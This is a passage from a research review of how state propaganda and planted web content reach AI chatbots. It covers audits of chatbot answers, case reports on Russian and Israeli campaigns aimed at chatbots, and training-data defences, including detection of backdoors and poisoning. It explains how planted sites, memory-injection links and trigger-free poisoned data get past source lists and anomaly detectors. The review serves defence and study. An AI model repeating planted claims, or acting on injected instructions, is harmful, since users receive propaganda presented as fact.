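The largest audit, published in the journal *PNAS* in December, found much lower rates. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a system that automatically generates questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Their summary of the results, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), reports that fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from those narratives. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

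| Audit | Questions | Systems | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | About false claims from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | Repeats the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 in English, ten of them very specific | 4 chatbots | Supports the claim; cites Pravda | 5%; 8% |
| Demos, July 2026 | About 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet, in English, French and German | 5 models, tested through developer access | Endorses the claim or treats the outlet's reporting as legitimate | 16.6% |
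| NPR, August 2026 | 30 in English, half of them leading | 6 chatbots | Falls short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | About data voids, with examples in English | 2 models | Repeats the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | About an election, in Russian, English and Latvian | 4 assistants | Cites a hostile-state source | 34.6%, 9.8% and 4.0% |
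| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 from propaganda and news | 5 models | Agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### The choice of questions

An auditor can get very different rates from the same chatbots on the same day, depending on which claims the questions cover. Alyukov and colleagues would have reported no Pravda citations if they had asked only about well-known claims. GDI's 70% shows how chatbots behave in a data void, but it is weak evidence of how they answer questions about the war in general.

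The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite state-linked sources. In October 2025 ISD reported that 18% of 300 queries produced an answer citing a source linked to the Russian state. The rate was just over 10% for neutral questions and almost a quarter for malicious ones designed to draw out pro-Russian views. This is partly defensible, because a person who asks for arguments on Russia's side may need Russian sources. There were also twice as many such citations on peace talks as on Ukrainian refugees.

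Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Small audits certainly give imprecise results, and asking the same question repeatedly helps less than it seems to. If a chatbot gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, so the second answer adds little information. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

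$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.5, Alyukov and colleagues' 416 answers, 32 to each question, would be worth only about 25 independent ones, and their margin of error would be about four times as wide as for 416 independent answers. Greene and Shapiro had about 15 answers per question, but with 6,000 questions their sample would still be worth about 11,000 independent answers.

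The choice of questions and the rules for counting failures explain the high rates in earlier audits better than small samples do. Chance errors go in both directions, and the small audit by Alyukov and colleagues produced one of the lowest rates. A very large audit that asked only leading questions about data voids would give a precise but misleading rate. The main advantage of Greene and Shapiro's design is that a fixed procedure picks the questions, so the auditors can't select the ones that produce alarming answers, and they can compare questions based on propaganda with ordinary ones.

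GDI's results also show how much a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers that ranged from finding no evidence to stating it as a fact. Alyukov and colleagues found that, in 17% of comparisons, repeated answers from Gemini differed on whether they supported a false claim, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots. One screenshot of a false answer is therefore poor evidence of what a chatbot usually tells people.

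### The effect of language

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that Russian-language answers were more than eight times as likely as Latvian ones to cite a hostile-state source. They got a similar result for the 2026 Swedish election, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources. They attribute most of the difference to how assistants choose sources. A search in Russian finds pages in Russian, and Russian state media publish a great many of them. They think Latvia's Russian-language media environment explains why the rate was higher there than in Sweden.

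ISD, by contrast, found that language made little difference, but it tested only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The two results are compatible because Russian state media have far more competition in those languages than in Russian. An audit in English alone, like NPR's, could therefore miss much of the propaganda that Russian speakers in the Baltic states are exposed to.

The language of a question can also change a chatbot's answer when the chatbot does not run a search. Waight and colleagues, who had found Chinese state media in training data, also asked commercial models about China's leaders and government, and the answers were more favourable in Chinese than in English. NPR reports that they found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, attributes this to the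 models' training data. If so, filtering search results would not remove the difference.

Prompting a model in Russian doesn't always push it towards the Kremlin's position, though. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's open model Gemma 3 and three versions that other developers had trained further. They presented ten disputes, such as whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, and asked each model to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian narrative. None of the models could search the web.

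When asked for a detailed analysis in Russian, Saiga, a version adapted for Russian speakers, gave the factual position 78% on average, while Lapa, a version for Ukrainian speakers, gave it 50.5%. That gap of 27.5 points compares with 19 in Ukrainian and 15 in English. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training text may have contained more writing that rebuts these narratives.

The percentages are an unreliable measure of belief. In one answer, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, but gave that position 35%. It gave 75% when the same question was worded more casually. The experiment is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that a model's answers will match the politics of the people it was built for.

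Chatbots may repeat propaganda more often in some languages partly because they are less accurate in those languages in general. Greene and Shapiro also tested chatbots on voting rules for the 2026 US election, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

### Citing a source and endorsing it

Some auditors count only citations because these are easier to classify than answers. FDD (2026), a report from the US think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, justifies this choice by noting that no universal standard exists for judging bias. The drawback is that a chatbot may cite a propaganda site to debunk it.

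Alyukov and colleagues measured both how often chatbots cited Pravda and how often they supported false claims. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support a false claim, and 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim didn't use a Pravda link to do so. Counting citations alone would therefore have wrongly flagged 30 answers and missed most of the false ones.

Counting Pravda links would also have identified the wrong chatbot as the most likely to support false claims. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, which must have cited the network in roughly three of every ten answers, but Gemini gave two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim. Greene and Shapiro likewise found that the best model depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

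The Latvian figures call for the same caution. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the answers were generally factual, so the 34.6% is not a rate of false answers. They also found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids don't explain the figure. Some of these citations may have been appropriate, since a Russian ministry's website is a reasonable source for what the ministry said. But the assistants rarely told users that a source belonged to a state, and a voter who follows such a link may go on to read much worse material.

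Citations give some indication of whether an answer is reliable. NPR found that Claude's failed answers contained state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. Alyukov and colleagues found that 12% of the answers citing Pravda supported a false claim, compared with about 4% of the other answers. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a falsehood, only one identified the site itself as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented its articles as one side of conflicting reports.

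A count of repetitions also includes answers that treat a claim cautiously. Claude's answer about Volnoye attributed the capture to Russia's Defence Ministry and said that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. A careful journalist might have written much the same, but GDI counted the answer as repeating the claim. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude. These rates are still high, but they are much closer than 70% to the rates in the other audits.

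An auditor can't always tell which sources a chatbot used. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to look for sources mentioned in the text of its answers. Citations can also be unreliable. NPR mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

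### Training, intent and real users

A false answer looks the same whether the falsehood came from training or from a web search, but the age of the claim can help tell them apart. The false claims in the NPR audit first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard put the questions to the chatbots in mid-July. Many of the claims were therefore probably too recent to be in the training data, which makes search the likelier source. For older claims, auditors could ask the same questions with search switched off. But even if the model then replies that it doesn't know, training may still have left it with a preference for the false answer.

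Live web search has probably led chatbots to repeat false claims more often, partly by reducing how often they decline to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, as the chatbots gained live web search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the rate of false claims therefore rose from 26% to 35%. If the questions they used to decline were no harder than the rest, about half of the overall increase from 18% to 35% occurred because they stopped declining questions.

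Even when search is clearly involved, it can be hard to tell which pages influenced the answers. GDI hid 191 sites linked to hostile states from Claude's search results, but this made no clear difference to how often Claude's answers agreed with the claims.

The answers also don't show what anyone intended. The Demos researchers argue that the Foundation to Battle Injustice surrounded its articles with technical details that made them more visible to AI systems. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile review on a security blog, accepts that leading questions got a false answer about one time in six, but objects that Demos did not show Russia had rigged the sites for AI. Websites used similar tricks to rise in search rankings long before chatbots. Leaked plans of Russian agencies are better evidence of intent than chatbot answers.

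Changes over time might help reveal a campaign, but they are difficult to interpret. Citations of hostile-state sources did not increase before the Latvian election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the citations resulted from the assistants' ordinary search practices rather than a coordinated operation. The lack of an increase is good evidence against a last-minute campaign, but a network that publishes thousands of articles every day, whether or not there is an election, would not produce an increase either.

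Audits also leave out how often people ask such questions. If users ask N questions, a share q of them concern a given kind of topic, and chatbots give false answers to a share r of those, the number of false answers is

$$N \times q \times r$$

An audit estimates only r, the rate at which chatbots repeat a falsehood when asked about it, and doesn't measure how often people ask. Suppose one question in a million is about a data void, and chatbots repeat the falsehood in 70% of their answers. Suppose also that one question in a thousand is about the war in general, and chatbots get 1% of those wrong. The general questions would then produce about 14 times as many false answers as the questions about data voids.

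Google told NPR that the test questions were rare and not representative of normal use. Only the companies can check this, and Alyukov and colleagues have asked them to publish aggregated data on what people ask. Leading questions may be more realistic than Google implies, since someone who has just seen a false story on social media may well ask why the event happened instead of whether it did. An event can also suddenly make an obscure topic popular, before reliable outlets have covered it.

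The harm also depends on what people would have read instead. NPR ran its questions through four ordinary search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines by a comparable standard, which counted a failure only when a chatbot did not challenge the claim at all. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

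Companies also respond to audits. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Repeating the test with the same questions may therefore show an improvement that doesn't extend to other false claims.

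## Case reports: campaigns and incidents on record

Audits of chatbots' answers rarely reveal who, if anyone, tried to influence them. Case reports instead start with a campaign, which journalists reconstruct from leaked files, public filings and their own tests. To show that a campaign changed what chatbots tell people, a report needs evidence that someone meant to influence chatbots, that the campaign's material went online, that chatbots used it, and that their answers would otherwise have been different.

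### The Social Design Agency files

The US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm, for supporting Kremlin disinformation campaigns. In May and June 2026, several news organisations reported on what appear to be leaked internal files from the firm. Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, for the Bloomberg News article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) covered the same leak in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, for Delfi Estonia and OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists.

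One file, titled "Projects 2026", lists eight projects, some of them already under way. The largest by volume is a reference site for Germany, a "self-filling knowledge base" run by AI that supposedly held more than 200,000 pages. A January plan set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. An outside agency can't train ChatGPT, so the word may mean only that staff would publish pages and check whether chatbots picked them up. At that rate, staff would edit about 0.6% of the site in a year. The other pages are presumably there to make it look like an ordinary encyclopedia.

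A proposal for Armenia, dated less than two months before the country's June 7 election, describes the method in more detail. The operators would copy Wikipedia, watch which pages drew the most readers, and insert their own claims into those pages, including invented crimes by a leading politician. They planned to host the copy in Turkey to hide its origin and hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

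The files are probably genuine, although most carry no SDA logo. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that the content and style fit SDA documents that became public in 2024. Old internet address records show that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed, nearly all of them at one Russian address that also appears in the files. The leak also contains previously unpublished photographs of pig heads, taken before a group left them outside mosques in and around Paris in September 2025. However, Laine and colleagues point out that many files name no author and could have come from the SDA, the Russian presidential administration or somewhere else.

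Some of the plans became websites. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites with Russian-language pages about Armenia. One page, on the Armenian diaspora, appears to be a Wikipedia article with mentions of the end of the Soviet Union removed. The company hosting that page's site had an office in Turkey, as the proposal recommended. But the sites' owners had registered them in January, three months before the date on the proposal, so either the proposal described work that had already begun or the sites belonged to a related project. The sites' provider suspended them two days after the election.

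Neither investigation reports that a chatbot used any of these pages. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that copies of Wikipedia can last, because their owners don't have enough editors to keep them current. Outdated copies will probably attract few human readers, but a crawler will collect them as readily as current pages. A bigger obstacle may be that developers remove duplicates from their training data and could discard pages that match Wikipedia almost word for word. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that English-language chatbots might be able to guard against this kind of poisoning. She was more worried about smaller languages, in which companies may have too few specialists to spot manipulative sources.

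### A debunked story about Armenia's prime minister

The best evidence that a campaign against Armenia reached chatbots comes from a different story, based on faked videos of two rock musicians. In March 2026, videos on social media appeared to show Dave Mustaine of Megadeth and Dani Filth of Cradle of Filth criticising Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan. The fact-checking unit of CivilNet, an Armenian news outlet, established that the videos were made by altering real footage. Months later, the unit asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan, and they said yes in 11 of 24 answers (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*).

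The question was part of a larger test of seven false stories. For each story, CivilNet wrote a neutral question, a leading question and a request for propaganda. It put each of these to the free versions of the four chatbots twice in each of three languages, Armenian, Russian and English, and collected 504 answers. Of the 168 answers to neutral questions, only 12 were wrong, and 11 of those were about the artists. The other six stories accounted for 144 of the neutral answers and just one of the errors.

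Leading questions produced even fewer failures, at 4.2%. CivilNet suggests that an openly false premise may make a model more cautious. When the researchers told a chatbot to play a role such as a pro-Russian analyst and argue for the story, 53.3% of the answers contained propaganda. That figure measures whether a chatbot will write propaganda when told to, which is weak evidence of what it believes, since a model can argue for a claim it would otherwise reject.

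The artists story is the exception, and there are two different explanations for it. CivilNet treats the answers as traces of the fake videos and connects them to LLM grooming. But the answers it quotes name people other than those in the videos. Claude's main example was Serj Tankian, the singer of System of a Down, and Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. CivilNet could find no such criticism from any of them and concluded that Gemini had embellished a story already in circulation.

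Gemini may instead have guessed. Almost every head of government has been criticised by some well-known artist, so "yes" is a reasonable guess for a model that has no information about the subject, and the model will then name artists with an Armenian connection. An answer naming Mustaine or Filth would suggest that it came from the videos, since there is little other reason to link either man to Pashinyan. An answer naming Tankian could come from the videos or from a guess.

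A control would help to separate the two. If the chatbots said yes just as often about the prime minister of a similar country that no such campaign had targeted, the videos would not be needed to explain the result. CivilNet carefully documented the false answers, which are a failure either way, but they are weak evidence that anyone planted a belief.

### Israeli money for websites that chatbots read

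Israel's campaign is easier to document because American law requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register and file their contracts. In 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* quotes the contract, which requires the firm to provide "websites and content to deliver [generative pre-trained transformer] framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using websites to influence search engines and chatbots. He defended this as correcting false claims with accurate information, and pointed out that his filings disclosed it.

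The firm has set up at least 11 sites on subjects such as Iran, international law and economic cooperation. Each has its own name and identity and carries a notice that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that most of the sites get only a few hundred unique visitors a month. It describes one article claiming that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations, and another casting doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl.

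The contract's often reported value of $46.5 million is a poor guide to how much Israel spends on influencing chatbots. An updated agreement filed by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, all described as digital advertising. Its stated purpose is a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, and it does not mention AI. The firm also runs a text-messaging campaign, and its earlier contract required paid advertising to be seen at least 50 million times a month.

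Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from the campaign's sites, but declined to provide data (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, 2026). The team had built an imitation AI search system to predict which pages chatbots would pick up, but pages that do well in that system may not do well with ChatGPT. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner also failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites.

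These failures are also weak evidence. If chatbots cited the network in 5% of relevant answers, a single query would usually miss it, and 20 independent queries would all miss it about 36% of the time. Search results also change, as Anthropic told the Washington Examiner.

Drop Site News reached the opposite conclusion in July, after analysing chatbots' answers and training data and showing the analysis to disinformation experts. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), the investigation found that many chatbots, particularly Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, had been trained on data from the sites, and that others often cited the sites without identifying them as part of an Israeli operation. If so, the campaign has reached chatbots, whereas nobody has shown that the SDA's encyclopedias have.

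The finding about citations is easier to accept than claims about training, because anyone can open a link in an answer. Claims about training are harder to check from outside because neither Microsoft nor Google publishes its full training data, and a chatbot that appears to know a page may have just looked it up. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew works on the project, told Axios that it aims to make pages more likely to be retrieved. He said it was a misconception that anyone could persuade AI systems directly.

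Showing that chatbots' answers changed is harder still. Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) mentions that Drop Site asked one chatbot whether more military cooperation would benefit the United States. People disagree about that for reasons unrelated to Parscale, so no one can trace a favourable answer to him without knowing what the chatbot would have said before his sites existed.

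### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a second Israeli contractor, the advertising firm Piro, launched a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The site looks like that of an American think tank and published at least 100 reports in just over a week, none with a named author. According to a notice at the foot of the page, Piro created it for the Israeli government's advertising agency. 404 Media found invoices for $900,000 and $100,000 (*Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*).

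Piro's intentions are less certain than Parscale's, but there is strong circumstantial evidence that the site was meant to influence chatbots. Piro sells a service for shaping what chatbots say about its clients, and its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg advertised that service on LinkedIn the month before the site began publishing. The site includes a file designed to help language models read it, and its headlines are questions that people might type into a chatbot. AI-detection software, which can be wrong, classified all 15 articles that 404 Media and Responsible Statecraft tested between them as written by a language model. However, Piro's filed agreement does not mention chatbots, and Rosenberg told Politico that the work was meant to put accurate facts on the public record.

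Much of the material is selective rather than invented. The Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has entered a verdict, and counts zero trials and zero convictions. A reader could accept all of this and still be misled, because the absence of a verdict doesn't settle whether anyone committed the crimes. The measure Δ, which compares a true answer with a false one, would not detect this effect. Some reports even contradict the Israeli government. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that explanation.

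Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover articles when Politico tested them with questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. The site was weeks old, so the chatbots almost certainly found it by searching the web. This is good evidence that a new site with no reputation can be cited in answers on one of the most heavily reported subjects in the world, where data voids should be rare. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether the articles changed the substance of the answers.

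A few of Hanover's claims would be easy to trace. In one report, the institute says it examined the 36 most-watched explainer videos about Israel and Gaza and found contested claims in 19 of them. If that count is the institute's own, a chatbot that repeats it must have got it from Hanover, directly or indirectly.

There is better evidence that the Israeli campaigns reached chatbots than that the SDA's did. The evidence of intent is also better in Parscale's case, because he confirmed it himself and it doesn't depend on authenticating a leak. The SDA files are stronger evidence of a plan to plant fabrications and conceal who was behind them. No published comparison isolates how much either country's sites changed chatbots' answers.

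### A wristband that didn't exist

Commercial fraud cases can show the link between planted content and AI output that is missing from the political cases. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation into paid services that filled the web with promotional articles about a nonexistent smart wristband, which several AI assistants later recommended as a top choice.

Before the articles appeared, there was nothing to read about the product, so a chatbot that recommended it by name must have been relying on them. That inference needs no baseline. The case is therefore much better evidence of cause and effect than the Armenian answers or the Israeli citations.

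It is also an easy case for the attacker, because an invented product is a perfect data void, with no other sources to contradict the planted claims. The same services might have had much less success getting chatbots to say that a popular wristband was dangerous. They are still a practical threat, because a fraudster can choose to sell a fake product and doesn't need to change what chatbots say about real ones.

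### Why the record is a poor guide to frequency

Journalists are more likely to hear about a campaign if it succeeds, leaks or has to file its contracts. Suppose 200 companies each try to get an invented product recommended, five succeed, and each success leads to a news story. The same five stories would appear if only five companies had tried and all had succeeded, so from the stories alone, the success rate could be 2.5% or 100%. Axios and the Washington Examiner did publish failed tests, but only because the contract was already news. Few editors would run a story about an unknown firm whose pages no chatbot had cited.

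Microsoft searched email traffic for links that try to write recommendations into an AI assistant's memory. Counting attempts partly avoids the bias of relying on reported successes, so the count is better evidence of how common the practice is among ordinary businesses, though not of how often it works.

The people with the most information about a campaign's results are usually those selling it. In an internal assessment, the SDA credited a false story about Volodymyr Zelensky buying flats in Dubai for his mother with 86 million views, 10 million of them from 19 "project contractors" who had shared it. For a similar story about Pashinyan buying a French villa, contractors supplied 2 million of 10.6 million views. The operators also counted it as a success that Pashinyan had to deny the story. None of these figures measures whether anyone believed the stories, and an agency that depends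 on Kremlin funding has an incentive to choose flattering ones. Clock Tower X has a similar incentive, since Israel evaluates it on "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches.

Election results and polls can't show whether the two campaigns worked either, because nobody knows what the results would have been otherwise. Pashinyan won his election decisively, and the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel rose from 53% to 60% in a year, according to a Pew survey that Axios cites. Those results might suggest that both campaigns failed, but wars and domestic politics affect votes and opinion far more than a few websites could.

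Researchers could test Hanover's effect on chatbots directly, and the American filings make this easier. Piro has given the Justice Department a copy of each Hanover report, so researchers know what Hanover published and which questions it hoped to answer. They could put those questions to an assistant many times, then hide the Hanover site from its search results and ask again. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers would be the site's effect through search. GDI has already used this method on Claude with sites linked to hostile states.

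## Tests of defences for training data: provenance and anomaly detection

Developers can stop a website from influencing a chatbot's later answers by hiding it from the chatbot's search results, but not if the model has already learned from the site's text. DFRLab therefore argues for auditing public web archives and filtering them before training. Developers can check where a document came from, look for documents that differ statistically from the rest, or compare a document's claims with a trusted reference.

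### What provenance checks prove

**File fingerprints.** If a curator publishes a fingerprint, or hash, beside each web address, anyone who downloads the page later can confirm that it is the file the curator saw. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and changes its pages, but it does not detect a page that was already false when the curator listed it. The check can also reject the more accurate version of a page, because a news story that was later corrected no longer matches its hash, while an uncorrected copy still passes.

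**Signed credentials.** Under C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, a publisher attaches a record of who made a piece of content and how they edited it, then signs the record with a secret key. A valid signature shows that the holder of that key signed this exact content, so a site imitating a newspaper can't produce the newspaper's signature. But RT could sign its own articles, and those signatures would be just as valid. A missing signature means little, since most web text has none and a site that copies an article can leave the record out.

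**Source lists.** A list of disreputable domains records its compilers' opinions of publishers. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a list finds propaganda in 2,183 search results in nine languages. Trained coders judged that 388 of the pages supported a pro-Kremlin narrative, such as that sanctions mainly hurt Europe. A list merged from four public collections flagged 137 of these (35%), along with about 180 other pages. Of the 251 pages it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites, including a commentary in the German newspaper *taz*.

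A page can support a narrative without stating a falsehood, so many of the missed pages may be legitimate opinion that a developer would want to keep. The coders also agreed with one another only moderately. Judging pages by their text worked better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of the pages it flagged did support a narrative. Smaller models often mistook a page that discussed a narrative for one that endorsed it.

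A filter's effect on a belief also depends on how much honest text it removes. Suppose a training set has k planted and h honest documents on a disputed point, and a filter removes a share r of the planted ones and f of the honest ones. The planted share of what remains is

$$s = \frac{k(1-r)}{k(1-r) + h(1-f)}$$

With 250 planted and 1,000 honest documents, the planted share, s, starts at 20%. The list that Tonneau and colleagues tested removed 35% of the supporting pages and about 10% of the others. At those rates, s would fall only to about 15%. If a filter removes planted and honest documents at the same rate, s doesn't change.

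### TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter used in practice. The Latvian company Tilde trained this 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens covering 34 European languages. Its developers first removed documents from blocklisted domains, including sites linked to propaganda. Authorities such as Latvia's media regulator have banned many such sites.

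The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers sorted it into 200 topics using a method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

This second step selects by subject, so it removes independent reports from Ukraine and sound histories of the Second World War along with the propaganda. If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, compared with 9.8 billion in the model's entire Latvian collection. Deleting a whole subject leaves little false text to learn from, but it also leaves the model with less knowledge for checking a false document that it retrieves later. The topic filter covered only Russian, so propaganda in the other 33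 languages was caught only if it came from a blocklisted domain.

The developers also removed repeated text, treating a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had already appeared. This should catch many lightly edited copies. The English collection was too large for this method, so they relied on whatever deduplication its original curators had done.

TildeOpen shows that a fairly small developer can do this kind of filtering. It is weaker evidence that the filtering protects a model's beliefs, because the base model's benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions. To measure this, the developers would have to train a second model on the unfiltered text and ask both models about the disputed subjects.

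### Proposals for comments and open pages

A domain list can't catch a false comment on a reputable site. Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers process web pages, but haven't tested them. They tested only one defence, having a model rewrite the pages, and it left about two-thirds of the false claims in place.

They first suggest separating comments from the article and either deleting them or filtering them on their own. A false comment would no longer benefit from the quality of the article above it. The change looks practical, since 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress, whose layout is familiar. The drawback would be greater on forums, where the comments are the content.

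They also suggest giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. These make up only about 0.8% of all pages, so a developer would lose little text. An attacker willing to register accounts would avoid the penalty.

The remaining idea is to compare successive crawls of a page and flag those where new user comments have appeared. Honest comments are new too, so a flag would be a better reason to wait or check more closely than to delete. Waiting gives moderators time to act, as delaying Wikipedia's copies by a day would, but few websites have as many volunteers checking them. A comment that survives until the next crawl would no longer be flagged as new.

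All three suggestions concern text on other people's pages. They would not affect a network such as Pravda, which owns its sites.

### How anomaly detection finds a trigger

Anomaly detection means finding suspect data because it differs statistically from the rest. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a method for image classifiers that uses the poisoned network itself. The trigger may be a single pixel, too small to stand out in the raw image. But a network that learns the backdoor has to rely on that pixel to predict the attacker's label, so the trigger becomes prominent in its internal representation of the image, which is a long list of numbers. The method has five steps:

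1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each label, collect the representations R(x) of its examples and subtract their average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which these examples vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, about one and a half times as many as an attacker might have planted, and train again from scratch.

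Suppose 100 film reviews have the same label, and five of them contain a trigger. In one direction, the 95 honest reviews centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the five planted ones are at 12, so the average is 0.6. Each planted review scores (12 − 0.6)², or about 130, while an honest review at 2 scores about 2. Removing the seven highest-scoring reviews deletes all five planted reviews and two honest ones. The planted reviews also add about 6.8 to the variance in this direction, where honest reviews contribute about 1, so step 3 will find this direction.

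If the five planted reviews instead have no trigger and are at 1, they add less than 0.05 to the variance, so that direction does not stand out. Even if the developer knew which direction to check, each planted review would score only 0.9, and the filter would delete unusual honest reviews first.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is large enough:

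$$\lVert \mu_{\text{honest}} - \mu_{\text{planted}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group and ε is the planted share. When the planted share is 5%, the group averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. The required gap rises to about 77 at 0.1%, and to about 1,900 at 0.00016%, the planted share of tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest model. The method may work with smaller gaps than the proof requires. But Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of planted documents at every scale, so the attack gets no harder as training sets grow, while the planted share shrinks and the proof's condition becomes harder to meet.

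In experiments with 5,000 images per label and 250 or 500 planted ones, the filter often removed every planted image. In the hardest case in the main results, 57 of the 250 planted images remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training on the untrusted data. They record the activations of the network's last hidden layer for each example, group them by label, compress them, and split each group into two clusters. If a label has been poisoned, one cluster is large and contains the clean examples, while the other is small and contains the planted ones. Otherwise the two clusters are usually similar in size, at worst about 70 to 30.

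They tested this on film reviews by adding an invented signature to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The method split the reviews labelled negative into clusters of 4,798 and 479, and identified the planted ones perfectly. The small cluster's most typical words included "good" and "fun", which is odd for negative reviews. When the researchers trained a new model without that cluster, it classed 95% of the removed reviews as positive, confirming that the labels were wrong.

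Both methods depend on a mark that the planted examples share and the network relies on. Fluent false claims have no such mark: a sentence that wrongly dates a bridge to 1932 differs from the true sentence by one digit, and a model needs no new internal feature to learn it. Ordinary pretraining text also has no labels, so a developer would first have to decide which documents to compare.

### Tests on text without triggers

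*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both methods on poison without a trigger. The training set paired 1,200 descriptions of programming tasks with code, and up to 20% of the pairs contained working but insecure code. Such code resembles a planted false claim because it looks much like the honest version.

The results use F1, which combines the share of planted examples caught with the share of flags that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Even at the highest dose, spectral signatures reached at most 0.34, catching about 60 of the 240 planted examples and wrongly flagging about as many clean ones. Activation clustering reached at most 0.40, and one version of it classed 61% of the examples as poisoned when none were.

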